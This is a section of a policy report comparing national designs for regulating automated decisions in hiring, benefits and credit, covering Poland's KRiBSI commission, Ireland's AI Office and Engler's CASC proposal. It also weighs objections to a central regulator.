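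No one can test a general-purpose model for every possible use, so an approval process works best on a particular application, such as a benefits system built on the model, supported by documentation from the model's developer. The AI Now Institute also warns that approval could turn into "check-box certification" and distract from enforcing existing law. For example, a benefits department could answer every complaint by pointing to its certificate.

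### Poland's commission

By early 2026, 19 of the 27 EU member states had named or proposed market surveillance authorities for the AI Act, and 17 of these divided the work among several existing bodies, according to *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), a study by the European think tank interface. Lithuania gave the whole task to its telecoms regulator. Only Poland chose to create a new institution, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI in its Polish initials), as its sole market surveillance authority.

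The Ministry of Digital Affairs, which drafted the law, justified this by pointing to Poland's shortage of AI specialists. It argued that having every regulator build its own team would be inefficient and would leave public bodies bidding against one another for the same few people. Both arguments are plausible and resemble Tutt's point about expertise. But they support pooling the experts, which a coordinating office could also do, so the shortage alone does not justify a single enforcer.

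In September 2025 the digital ministry proposed an independent commission with its own bureau to do the daily work. It planned to spend 448.15 million zloty (about €105 million) over ten years and to employ 100 people in the bureau by 2027. The finance ministry objected that the AI Act did not require a new body with its own budget. It suggested giving the work to a unit within the digital ministry, and later proposed housing the commission in the telecoms regulator. The digital ministry then submitted two versions of the bill to a government committee, one with the independent bureau and one in which the ministry itself would supply the staff. On 12 February 2026 the committee approved the cheaper version, which cut the ten-year budget to about 278 million zloty (about €65 million) and the planned staff to 70.

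The budget fell by 38% and the staff by 30%, so the annual budget per planned post fell from about 448,000 zloty in the first version to 397,000 in the second. This is a crude measure, since the money has to cover more than salaries, but a smaller budget per post will not help an authority that has to outbid private employers for specialists.

| Body | Staff | Task |
|---|---|---|
| KRiBSI, plan of September 2025 | 100 by 2027 | All market surveillance under the AI Act in Poland |
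| KRiBSI, plan of February 2026 | 70 by 2027 | The same |
| AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency | About 30 in mid-2025 | One of seven Spanish authorities, with a coordinating role |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 in early 2026 | General-purpose models across the EU, plus policy, research and international work |

KRiBSI does not look small on these figures, and interface rightly calls its budget "not negligible". But the Polish figures are plans, whereas the others count current staff. The table also leaves out the staff of Spain's six other authorities, while KRiBSI's 70 staff would have to cover hiring, benefits, credit and every other field in the Act.

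### The final law

The Polish daily Rzeczpospolita reported in *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* on 24 July 2026 that President Karol Nawrocki had signed the law (Rzeczpospolita, 2026). The official journal published it three days later as *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2026). The law keeps the February compromise on staff and the seats for existing regulators.

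The commission has seven members: the chair, two deputies whom the chair appoints after an open competition, and one member each from the competition and consumer office, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator. Decisions need a simple majority with at least five members present, and the chair breaks ties. If the chair and deputies vote together, the other four can outvote them only when all four attend. If one of the four is absent, the vote is tied at three each and the chair decides. By law, these four receive no pay for their work on the commission, which gives them little incentive to attend every meeting.

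The choice of who sits on KRiBSI matters as much as its voting rule. The financial supervisor has a seat, which gives KRiBSI a specialist in credit. It has no specialist in employment or public benefits, because neither the labour inspectorate nor any benefits body has a seat. The data protection authority has no seat either. The chair may invite other public bodies in an advisory role, and bodies that protect fundamental rights may attend without a vote. KRiBSI will therefore have to develop its own expertise in employment and public benefits or rely on other bodies for it.

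### Staff inside the ministry

Ministry employees will carry out the commission's daily work, including its inspections. A draft from January 2026 would have given the chair sole authority over personnel matters in their unit. The February draft returned this authority to the ministry's director general, who only has to cooperate with the chair. The final law keeps that wording. The chair's and deputies' salaries come out of the minister's part of the state budget. If the commission lacks the resources that the AI Act requires, the minister must act.

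As safeguards, the law declares the commission's members independent, along with the employees when they work on its behalf, and allows only the commission to issue decisions on violations. These provisions would help if a minister tried to dictate a ruling, but subtler pressure is harder to prevent. Suppose the commission wants to examine software that the digital ministry supports. The inspector would be an employee of that ministry, and its head of personnel would have a say in the inspector's career. The inspector might drop a difficult line of inquiry without being ordered to. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently, and interface is right that only practice will show whether the Polish arrangement meets that standard.

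A shortage of staff could also weaken enforcement directly. For a fee of 150 zloty, a company can ask the commission for a binding opinion on how the rules apply to its product, and the application must include the company's own legal view. If the commission does not reply within 30 days, or 60 in especially complex cases, the company's view counts as the commission's opinion. A vendor's view that its CV-ranking tool is not high-risk could therefore become binding because the commission lacked the staff to reply in time. The commission can later correct a mistaken opinion, but the company cannot suffer for having relied on it in the meantime. The deadline helps businesses, but an understaffed regulator should not have accepted it.

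### The first chair

The Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, appoints the chair of the country's AI commission (KRiBSI) with the Senate's consent. Only the Sejm's speaker or a group of 35 deputies may nominate a candidate (Łozińska, *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?*, 2026). On 10 September 2026 a group of 22 civil society organisations called for a public list of candidates and a public hearing (Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog, *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI*, 2026). The next day the only candidate was Pamela Krzypkowska, a deputy director of the digital ministry's GovTech department, according to *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* (Łozińska, 2026).

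At the Senate hearing on 15 September, civil society representatives asked her about the regulator's independence. She said the first inspections would cover systems that assess emotions at work and apps that "undress" people in photographs, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). The Sejm appointed her on 18 September, subject to the Senate's consent, according to WirtualneMedia.pl's *Sejm powołał szefową Komisji Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa AI* (2026). The law treats a month's silence from the Senate as consent. By 30 September, Rzeczpospolita had interviewed her as chair in *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), under a headline about the first complaints. By early November, KRiBSI's website reported that the commission had held its first meeting and opened its online services.

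Krzypkowska, the first chair, came from the ministry that supplies the commission's staff and money, and days before the hearing she was the only candidate on the list. Her background does not show that she will favour the ministry. The law requires the chair to have a substantial record in AI and three years of management experience in computing, and in a country with few specialists some of the obvious candidates will work for the government. But a founder who wanted the public to trust the regulator would have set a longer nomination period.

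It is too early to judge the commission's work on benefits, hiring or credit, because the AI Act's duties for systems in these areas have not yet taken effect. Emotion assessment at work is a practical place to start, since the Act already bans most of it.

### What a founder has to decide

The founder of a single regulator first has to choose its legal form, which can be a separate agency with its own employees, part of an existing regulator, or a commission that relies on a ministry. A separate agency best protects independence but usually costs the most. If the money is not available, putting the commission inside an established regulator, as the Polish finance ministry once suggested, is arguably better than putting it inside a ministry. The host might put its older duties first, but the inspectors would not work for a minister. The founder also has to choose between a single head and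 a board. Tutt admired the CFPB for combining one director with protection from political dismissal, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president must be free to dismiss that director, so a new American regulator could not copy this design.

Appointment and dismissal need separate rules. The Polish chair serves for five years, at most twice, and cannot belong to a political party. Parliament can dismiss the chair only on listed grounds, such as a criminal conviction, a conflict of interest or an illness of more than three months. It cannot dismiss the chair over an unwelcome decision, which is the main protection a regulator needs. It also cannot dismiss the chair for incompetence, so it might have to keep a poor one for years. If the chair resigns or dies, the minister picks which deputy takes over until parliament appoints a successor. It would be safer for the law to name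 the deputy in advance.

A regulator can be funded by the state or by the companies it supervises. State funding lets a government punish the regulator by cutting its budget, though a separate line in the state budget, fixed for several years, reduces this risk. Fees make the regulator depend on the industry and on the number of products it processes. In Poland, even the 150-zloty fee for an opinion goes to the ministry.

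Tutt and Poland differ most on the regulator's powers. Under the AI Act, vendors of systems for hiring, benefits and credit generally assess their own compliance before sale, and the authority checks afterwards. Poland's KRiBSI can demand documents and access to computer systems, including data in the cloud, but by default it inspects remotely and gives at least seven days' notice. It can go on site or skip the notice period only if it has grounds to suspect harm to life, health, safety or fundamental rights. The Dutch data protection authority had to see the benefits office's screens to establish what written answers had concealed. Remote access to a live system could reveal the same thing, but a week's notice gives the organisation time to change what the inspector will see. Whoever sets up a regulator should let it make unannounced visits without first requiring evidence of harm, since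 a visit may be the only way to get that evidence.

Polish law makes KRiBSI responsible for both enforcing the rules and supporting innovation and competitiveness. These tasks can conflict when a promising company sells a flawed product, so whoever sets up a regulator should state in its mandate which comes first.

The last choice is how to divide authority between the new regulator and existing ones. Tutt wanted his agency to have the final say on algorithmic safety whatever the product, although he accepted that other agencies might keep primary responsibility for their own technologies. The Polish law lists the bodies KRiBSI must cooperate with, including the financial supervisor on financial institutions' systems and the data protection authority on certain tests of new systems. But the list sets no deadline for sharing a file and no procedure for resolving disagreements. If a bank's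 scoring model satisfies the financial supervisor but KRiBSI thinks it discriminates, the bank needs to know whose order to follow. A founding law should settle that and require each body to pass on complaints that belong to another.

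## Sharing oversight among existing regulators

Most European governments that have settled on a design leave each regulator in charge of its own field and try to make it better at dealing with software, rather than creating a new enforcer as Poland did. One way to do this is to give sectoral regulators new powers, as Alex Engler proposed for the United States. Another is to set up a coordinating office that supports them, as Ireland did in the summer of 2026. The Irish law also gives regulators some new powers.

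### New powers for sectoral regulators

Engler's CASC, the label that an American agency could attach to a category of tools, has a four-stage procedure. The agency first finds and documents a category that affects something it already regulates. Engler's usual example is hiring software, which would fall to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against workplace discrimination.

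Engler would next have the agency investigate, using administrative subpoenas, which are demands for evidence that an agency can make without going to court first. In an interview for FedScoop's *A new idea for AI regulation*, he described an EEOC that collects data, code and models and interviews the companies that develop and use the tools. The agency would have to give notice and protect personal data and trade secrets, and it could investigate only tools with a significant effect on matters within its remit. Reaching vendors matters because, as Engler pointed out in 2023, the EEOC could not directly enforce discrimination law against a company that built and sold a biased tool and had to pursue the employers who used it.

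If the investigation shows that the category meets the CASC criteria, the agency writes rules, with the usual opportunity for the public to comment. The Brookings paper lists eight subjects the rules could cover:

- telling people that a tool is in use
- explaining its results
- letting people correct their data
- accuracy and testing
- non-discrimination
- privacy
- an alternative without the algorithm, where someone has a reasonable case for one
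- keeping the data, code and documentation for a set period

The agency would choose only the subjects that address the risks it had found. For CV-ranking tools, the last item matters more than it appears to, because an inspector can't reconstruct why a tool rejected someone two years ago if the vendor has since overwritten the model.

The final stage is monitoring. The agency would keep using subpoenas to check whether the rules still fit the tools. It could also ask a court for an injunction, compensation for the people affected, or civil penalties.

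Only one agency would have CASC powers over each category. Where agencies' responsibilities overlap, Engler suggests that they either write the rules together or sign a memorandum giving the category to one of them. Six agencies, for example, jointly proposed quality standards for software that values homes. A vendor would then face one set of rules for each use of its product.

Exclusivity works less well for a product with several uses, such as Equifax's employment and income records. Engler defines a category by the role a tool plays, so lending, hiring and benefits would probably be three categories under different agencies. Each agency could demand much the same material from Equifax, and the plan does not require them to compare their findings. Exclusivity also makes giving a category to the wrong agency a serious mistake, because no other agency can take over with the same powers if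 the first loses interest.

CASC would also give the agencies more work without more staff. Engler acknowledges this and suggests more funding, hiring programmes or a central pool of expertise. Congress has not enacted the plan, so the case for it rests only on its design.

### The AI Act's three kinds of authority

EU member states must organise oversight around three kinds of national authority. Market surveillance authorities check AI systems once they are on the market. They can demand a vendor's documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. They can demand source code only as a last resort, when other evidence does not settle whether a system complies.

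Notifying authorities approve and monitor the organisations that certify certain systems before sale. They matter little for hiring, benefits and credit. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how countries implement the Act, outside certification applies mainly to some biometric systems and to AI in products that already need such certification, such as medical devices.

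The third group is existing bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, which can request documentation under Article 77 of the Act. If the documents do not show whether a system has violated someone's rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to have the system tested. Article 77 does not let them fine a vendor or order it to make changes, so an equality body that finds a biased hiring tool has to use its own powers under discrimination law or persuade another authority to act.

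The Act also encourages states to share oversight among regulators. By default, the financial supervisor is the market surveillance authority for AI that banks use in their financial services, although a state may choose another body if it ensures coordination. Oversight of a single credit decision can therefore be split. The financial supervisor would examine a scoring model that a bank built itself, but a score bought from a credit bureau could fall to a different authority if the bureau is not a regulated financial institution. Marcelin (2026) notes in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that law enforcement systems may also have a separate supervisor.

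### How many countries share the work

By interface's count, 17 of the 19 national designs in early 2026 shared the work among several bodies. The deadline for designating market surveillance and notifying authorities was 2 August 2025, but on 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted only nine states that had designated both. Another 12 had done so in part or only made proposals, and six had designated neither. Poland's law followed in July, bringing the total to at least ten. All 27 states, however, had named their Article 77 bodies, probably because doing so takes no powers away from anyone.

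A week before the 2025 deadline, when 21 states had not yet submitted an implementing law, the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* examined the delays. It attributes them to slow legislatures, national politics and disputes over who would get which powers. In France the disputes reportedly lasted for months. A government that creates a single regulator avoids some of these disputes, though Poland's ministries still had many others.

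Totals differ between sources, mostly for harmless reasons. The official Irish list has 15 competent authorities, or 13 without the two government ministers. Interface's figures imply that two states, Lithuania and Poland, have a single market surveillance authority. The Future of Life Institute's tracker adds Cyprus, where the communications commissioner is also the notifying authority, and lists only a government minister for Hungary.

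Other differences come from the definitions. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) classifies 67% of 30 European countries as "federated" and 26.7% as centralised. Its centralised group includes the Netherlands, which plans to use ten authorities, because one body stands out. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, counts every product-safety body, including the Greek recycling agency. That total is alarming for a manufacturer but is little help in assessing oversight of hiring, benefits or credit. A vendor of CV-ranking software will usually deal with a handful of authorities in each country.

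### Ireland's AI Office

Ireland's president signed the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act on 21 July 2026. Nine days later the government announced the AI Office of Ireland and its first chief executive, Paul Byrne, who came from the Medical Council (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026*, 2026). The government appointed a chair and board in early August (The Irish Times, *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, 2026).

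Enforcement stays with the existing regulators, including the Central Bank for financial firms, the Data Protection Commission, and the Workplace Relations Commission, which deals with employment disputes. Unlike Poland's commission, this group has specialists in credit and employment. It has no specialist in welfare benefits, although the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about public bodies, is one of the nine Article 77 bodies.

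According to *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a guide for members of the Irish parliament, the Office coordinates the authorities, helps them share information, supports joint investigations and gives them access to technical and legal experts. It also promotes AI innovation and literacy. Parliament passed the bill without amendment, so the guide's description also applies to the Act.

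The law protects the Office's coordinating role from ministers fairly well. A minister can order the Office to comply with government policy on AI, but the order cannot cover how the Office coordinates the authorities, shares information, provides experts or decides on fines. Parliament also receives a copy of every order. The minister has more influence over people and money. The Office needs ministerial approval to appoint staff, and the minister chose the first board, though later members will come through the public appointments service.

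Funding is the weakest part of the Irish design. An early draft would have let the authorities charge the companies they regulate a levy, but the government dropped the levy and expects the authorities to work within their existing budgets, according to the law firm Matheson's *A deep dive into the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). The Workplace Relations Commission therefore has a difficult new task but no new source of income. The Office's experts could make up for some of this if it has enough of them.

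The Office may also become an enforcer. The AI Act requires each country's single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority. The Irish law made the Office the contact point but did not give it that status. In *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026), Matheson expected the government to correct this by statutory instrument within weeks. Little will change if the Office receives only the title, but if it also receives its own cases, it will sometimes compete with the regulators it is supposed to help. The government also promised a second law for the autumn, because the EU's amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July, six days after the president signed the first law.

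### The Dutch and British arrangements

The Dutch plan gives the coordinating role to two regulators that also enforce. Under draft legislation published in April 2026, ten authorities, including the two financial supervisors, would supervise AI in their own fields. The data protection authority and the State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure would coordinate them, with the inspectorate as the single point of contact. The legislation was still a draft in June 2026. Denmark has had a similar but smaller arrangement in force since August 2025. Its Agency for Digital Government coordinates and enforces alongside the data protection authority and the courts' administration.

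A coordinator that carries out its own inspections knows what other regulators need, and companies take its requests seriously. The Dutch data protection authority also has experience from dealing with the benefits office. But it would sometimes be a party to the disagreements it has to resolve. Two coordinators must also agree with each other before they can guide the other regulators.

Britain relies on its existing regulators to oversee AI and, as of December 2026, had no general AI statute giving them new powers. In its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government asked them to apply in their own fields five principles, including fairness, transparency and a way to contest decisions. These principles are not legally binding. In early 2024 the government asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI and offered £10 million to build regulators'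 skills.

Four of these regulators meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which dates from 2020. Its members are the competition authority, the data protection regulator, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how lenders treat customers. The forum has no powers of its own. Its most practical experiment was a one-year pilot from April 2024 that let a company submit one question and receive a joint, informal answer if its product concerned at least two of the four regulators.

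The forum is useful in credit, because lenders have to satisfy both the Financial Conduct Authority and the data protection regulator. It is much less useful in hiring, because the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, is not a member. In benefits, the data protection regulator is the only one of the four members with an obvious role. The membership reflects the forum's origins in the regulation of online services, so a similar forum for high-stakes decisions should have a different set of members.

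### The working parts of coordination

Regulators need to coordinate so that they can detect a problem whose effects are spread across their sectors. Suppose a vendor sells a tool that checks people's earnings, and the tool often finds no record for people with two surnames. An employer rejects some of these people, a bank refuses loans to others, and a benefits department stops payments to a third group. The employment, financial and data protection regulators each receive a few complaints, but none receives enough to justify a large investigation.

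**A lead agency.** One regulator should examine the vendor's software on behalf of all three, and each should then deal with the organisation in its own field. This avoids three technical investigations of the same fault and still leaves the bank with the supervisor that understands lending. Irish authorities can divide responsibilities this way through cooperation agreements, which they notify to ministers and publish. Regulators should agree on the lead before a case arises, because afterwards each may hope that another will pay for the work.

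A lead agency also needs a deadline. The GDPR requires authorities to cooperate on cross-border cases through a "one-stop shop", in which one country's authority takes the lead. The Uber case was complicated, but six years passed between the complaint in France and the Dutch fine, which is a long time for a driver without an account. The EU has since adopted new procedural rules for these cases.

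The employment regulator needs permission to send the vendor's file to the other two, because staff will hesitate if they might be breaking the law. In Ireland it is an offence to breach the AI Act's confidentiality rules without a reasonable excuse, so a cooperation agreement should state which documents may pass between which bodies. Irish authorities can make such agreements with each other and with the Article 77 bodies, the police and the tax authority, among others. They can also transfer a complaint to the authority responsible for it, so a person who chooses the wrong regulator does not have to start again.

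The Irish AI Office will also keep a register of serious incidents and prohibited uses. The register could help someone notice that three complaints concern the same product. But the incident reports come from vendors and cover only serious cases, and a vendor may not know that its tool fails for people with two surnames. Routine sharing of ordinary complaints would be more likely to reveal the pattern. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, papers from another overseer similarly revealed the pattern.

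During a joint inspection, the financial supervisor can ask about loans while the data protection authority examines the records, and the vendor has less opportunity to tell them different things. The Irish law lets inspectors take part in joint investigations and enter premises with a court warrant, but the provision refers to an article of the AI Act about systems that pose a serious risk in two or more member states. In a purely Irish case, inspectors would have to rely on each authority's ordinary powers of entry and on the Office's help in arranging the visit.

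**Shared technical staff.** The three regulators in the example need perhaps one good data scientist for a few weeks, and none can justify a permanent team. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) favour a "competence center" inside an existing authority, where lawyers and computer scientists form a team for each case. For Germany, they suggest placing it in the banking supervisor, which has experience with machine learning, or in the network regulator. They expect technical posts to be hard to fill.

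The host authority will be tempted to put its own cases first, so other regulators should have a guaranteed share of the team's time. Neither the proposal's outline nor the Irish law's general duty to "facilitate" access to experts provides this guarantee. National authorities can also ask for help from the EU's scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The panel serves all 27 countries as well as the Commission's AI Office, so it suits unusual questions better than routine inspections.

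**Common guidance.** Regulators should agree on what their shared terms mean. If the data protection authority thinks that spending 30 seconds on a file is not real human oversight, but the employment regulator accepts that it is, vendors will design for the more lenient regulator. In the EU, the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, advises on consistent practice. Regulators can produce such guidance quickly and cheaply, but it does not bind anyone who disagrees with it.

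Regulators that share oversight need a way to settle disputes. For example, the financial supervisor might want the vendor to match people by date of birth, while the data protection authority thinks this uses too much personal data. Ireland's law creates a cooperation forum where the two can discuss the disagreement, but the Office's main functions are to coordinate, support and advise, not to overrule an authority. The EU has a procedure for disputes between countries, in which the Commission decides whether a national measure was justified after another state objects, but it does not cover disputes between two regulators in the same country.

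Most such disputes will end in a compromise, and a coordinating office can help by setting a deadline. For the rest, the law could give the final say to the regulator whose field covers the automated decision, subject to appeal in court. The result would sometimes be worse than an expert arbiter's ruling, but the people with two surnames would not have to wait while the regulators argued.

### Coordination without a law in the United States

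American agencies tried to coordinate by agreement. On 25 April 2023, the EEOC, the consumer lending regulator CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division published a joint statement on discrimination and bias in automated systems. They pledged to enforce existing law whatever technology a company used. They also identified common sources of discrimination, such as unrepresentative data and models too opaque to check. Five cabinet departments, including Labor and Housing, joined a broader version in April 2024.

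The agencies needed no legislation to issue the statement, and they used it to tell employers and lenders that they could not blame the software. But it created no permanent office and did not oblige them to continue. Its force came from the agencies' leaders and the guidance each agency issued separately.

Agencies removed or withdrew much of that guidance after the change of administration in January 2025. The EEOC took its material on AI and employment discrimination off its website the same month. In April President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law on disparate impact, which covers practices that appear neutral but exclude one group more than others. Discrimination by software usually takes this form, since few vendors deliberately program a tool to discriminate. In May the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including a 2024 circular that applied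 credit-reporting law to algorithmic scores about workers.

The statutes remained in force. Lenders must still give refused applicants specific reasons, and workers can still sue employers over disparate impact, which Congress wrote into employment law in 1991. In 2025 the FTC continued to bring cases against companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do. A worker who suspects that a CV-ranking tool is biased therefore still has a legal claim, but is less likely to find a federal agency to investigate it. This is a serious loss because an individual applicant rarely has data on how the tool treated everyone else.

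CASC would have withstood part of this. An agency can quickly take guidance off its website, but to repeal a binding rule it has to go through rulemaking again and defend its reasons in court. It could still stop enforcing the rule, and under exclusive assignment no other agency could use CASC powers in its place. Ireland's cooperation forum has similar protection because it exists by statute, so a government would need parliament to abolish it. The government could still weaken the Office by refusing to approve new staff.

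## Weighing the objections to central oversight

Some critics of a central regulator prefer the existing regulators, while others want less regulation of any kind, but the two groups often use the same arguments. Most of these arguments target an agency with every power, like the one Tutt proposed. They are weaker against a central body that does only part of the work, so a country may have good reason to centralise its experts without centralising the power to issue fines.

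### Sector knowledge

In his Brookings paper, Engler argues that a central regulator would lack the knowledge that existing agencies have of the fields they supervise. A labour inspector knows which requirements an employer can reasonably set for warehouse work, and a banking supervisor knows why a lender might treat two people with the same income differently, but a machine-learning expert may not know either.

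A central regulator could hire labour lawyers and bankers too. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, addresses this possibility in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. The paper accepts that AI has a common core of technical knowledge and that collecting it in one place may help. But it argues that there is little benefit in bringing the expertise needed to judge particular uses into one agency, and that a regulator of every use would become "a miniature version of all of government".

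R Street's distinction is useful. Suppose a tool that ranks CVs for warehouse jobs shortlists fewer women than men because it rewards experience of heavy lifting. Comparing the shortlisting rates takes the same skill as comparing loan approval rates, so one team could do both. Deciding whether the job requires heavy lifting takes knowledge of warehouses and employment law. A central regulator should not decide that alone, but this is no reason for every regulator to have its own statisticians.

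### Two regimes for one decision

Engler's most convincing objection is that a central regulator would govern the software while sectoral regulators still governed the people who use it. He considers the human and algorithmic parts of these decisions inseparable and expects constant disputes over who is responsible for what.

If one regulator oversees the software and another oversees the managers, both could also miss discrimination that appears only when the two stages are combined. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a large employer. Its software shortlists 200 men (20%) and 170 women (17%), so the women's rate is 85% of the men's. Managers then hire 40 of the shortlisted men (20%) and 29 of the shortlisted women (17%), which is again a ratio of about 85%. Each stage passes the American four-fifths guideline, but the employer has hired 4% of the men who applied and 2.9% of the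 women, a ratio of 72.5%, which is below four-fifths.

The law could avoid this by giving the central regulator power over the whole decision, including the managers' part. But Engler says algorithms already make or affect most decisions in fields such as hiring and lending. The central regulator would therefore take over most of employment law, leaving the labour inspectorate with the employers who hire without software. It would be better to let the sectoral regulator judge the whole decision and require whoever tests the software to send that regulator the results.

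### Workload

Engler also expects a central regulator's workload to grow as software spreads, while the sectoral regulators have less and less to do. A legislature can respond by moving money and staff, and a single agency can move its own experts where they are needed. In *Integrated supervision in Norway*, Moss (2010) lists this flexibility among the advantages of Norway's financial supervisor, where she worked. Norway created the agency in 1986 by merging its banking and insurance supervisors.

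Her account also supports Engler's concern. A banking crisis began in 1987, and full supervision of insurance started only in 1992, after the agency had dealt with the banks. The agency grew from 71 employees in 1986 to 255 in 2010, partly because it also took on auditors, debt collectors and accountants. Norway did pay for the extra work, but full supervision of insurance still took six years to start. A central regulator dealing with a scandal in welfare benefits could neglect hiring systems for as long. Reserving a minimum number of inspectors for each field would reduce this risk but make the regulator somewhat less flexible.

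### Capture and political control

R Street's other main concern is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. It thinks agencies that write rules for a single industry are the most vulnerable, because the agency and the established companies both dislike disruption. Those companies could help design rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. R Street was writing after a US Senate hearing in May 2023 at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other witnesses called for regulation, and many senators warmly welcomed the call.

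This argument applies more to a regulator of AI developers than to a regulator of automated decisions, which would supervise vendors, banks, employers and government departments and so depend less on any one of them. Their interests also conflict, since an employer that has bought a biased tool wants the vendor to pay for the damage.

Dividing authority offers some protection against capture, but it also has risks. The American law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012) note in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that interest groups spend more when they must lobby several agencies. But if each agency has a veto, capturing one may be enough to block a decision. Companies can also play agencies off against each other. In some accounts of the 2008 financial crisis, banks approached sympathetic regulators to counteract a more aggressive one.

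Political control is a different risk, and it is serious when government departments are among the deployers. Freeman and Rossi suggest that Congress may sometimes divide authority to make policy harder for the president to control, because coordinating scattered agencies takes effort. Poland's commission relies on a ministry for its staff, which shows how exposed a single regulator can be. But a government that can choose the heads of several agencies can change all of their priorities. Dividing authority gave Americans little protection in 2025, when the EEOC and the CFPB both withdrew guidance within months of a change of administration.

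Other safeguards probably matter more than the number of regulators. Taylor and Fleming (1999), in *Integrated Financial Supervision*, describe how Norway, Denmark and Sweden protected their merged financial supervisors by funding them through industry levies and having a board oversee each one. Taylor and Fleming considered public disclosure of ministers' directives the strongest protection. Publishing directives costs almost nothing, so any regulator's founding law should require it. Even with these safeguards, formal independence may not last. Melbourne Regulation and Design Network's *Regulatory Faultlines* (2025), a policy brief on regulators in general, warns that nominally independent regulators very often have less autonomy in practice.

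### Delay and lost innovation

R Street argues that formal approval would slow AI down. Companies update their systems weekly or even daily, so an audit could be out of date before it was finished. Each required sign-off would also give opponents of AI a chance to block a product, and developers might move abroad. The article's title refers to the American drug regulator, but its argument rests on how quickly software changes, not on the record of drug approvals.

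The objection about delay applies to any requirement for approval before use, whichever body gives the approval. A labour inspectorate that licensed hiring tools would cause similar delays, while Poland's commission would not, because it has no general power of approval. A vendor selling the same product in three fields would probably wait less for one central approval than for three separate ones.

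Delay can also harm the people a regulator is meant to protect. In the invented trial of disability benefit software described earlier, staff would wrongly refuse about 120 more claims than the software would for every 10,000 they handled during a long review. Foreign residents, however, would be better off waiting, because the software did worse than staff on their claims. A regulator should compare a new system with the process it would replace and approve its safe uses early if it can.

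### Blurred accountability

If a central regulator clears a bank's scoring tool and the tool later turns out to discriminate, the bank can blame the regulator, which can blame the financial supervisor for failing to watch how the bank used the tool. This is a realistic concern, since the Melbourne Regulation and Design Network finds that the laws establishing regulators very often leave their roles unclear.

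Responsibility is no clearer when several regulators share a field. Freeman and Rossi report the view that two agencies with duplicate powers may each leave the work to the other. They add that politicians can take credit for popular decisions and blame unpopular ones on agencies they don't oversee. Whichever model a country chooses, its law should specify who is responsible for testing the software and who is responsible for letting a deployer keep using it.

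### One mistake repeated everywhere

A central regulator that misunderstands a fairness test will misapply it in every sector. The political scientist Martin Landau provided the theory behind this objection in a 1969 article defending duplication in government. He borrowed from engineering and communication theory, in which designers expect parts to fail and add spares. Freeman and Rossi, who cite the article, point out that if the agency responsible for offshore drilling enforces its safety standards weakly, a Coast Guard inspection of the same rig may still reveal the danger.

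Having several regulators examine every tool could greatly reduce the number of faulty tools that go undetected, provided the regulators make their mistakes independently. If each of three regulators misses 30% of faulty tools, only 2.7% would get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

But regulators often rely on the same evidence. Suppose that for 20% of faulty tools the vendor supplies a false test report that deceives every regulator, and that each regulator independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, because 12.5% of the remaining 80% is another 10%. But 20.2% of faulty tools now get past all three regulators, only a modest improvement on having one. The Dutch tax office's false answer about nationality was evidence of this kind.

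Dividing oversight by sector doesn't necessarily provide a backup either. Freeman and Rossi distinguish agencies that do the same job from agencies that do similar jobs in separate fields, and sectoral regulators are mostly the second kind. If the labour inspectorate misses a biased hiring tool, the financial supervisor will not catch it, because recruitment is outside its remit.

Landau's argument therefore supports a deliberate second check that uses different evidence. If a central team tests the vendor's model, for instance, a labour inspectorate could separately compare the people employers hired with those they rejected. A country can add this check to a central regulator as easily as to a group of sectoral ones.

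### Evidence from financial supervision

Finance is the best place to test these objections, because many governments have merged their financial supervisors. Moss lists 22 countries that had done so by 2009. In *Issues in the Unification of Financial Sector Supervision*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Abrams and Taylor (2000) weigh the arguments for having one supervisor of banks, insurers and securities firms. They find the strongest are economies of scale and better oversight of conglomerates, which are groups that combine several of these businesses. Their main worry is that a badly managed merger could reduce the country's supervisory capacity.

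Scandinavian experience supports the argument about scale. According to Taylor and Fleming, the agencies in Norway, Denmark and Sweden all believed they had become more efficient. They were also better at securing money than specialist agencies, and they could recruit and keep staff by offering a career. This evidence is partly the agencies' own assessment, but it is relevant to recruiting AI experts, who are also scarce. Finland achieved some of the same savings without a full merger by having its bank supervisor share the central bank's data collection and administration, though it did merge its supervisors in 2009.

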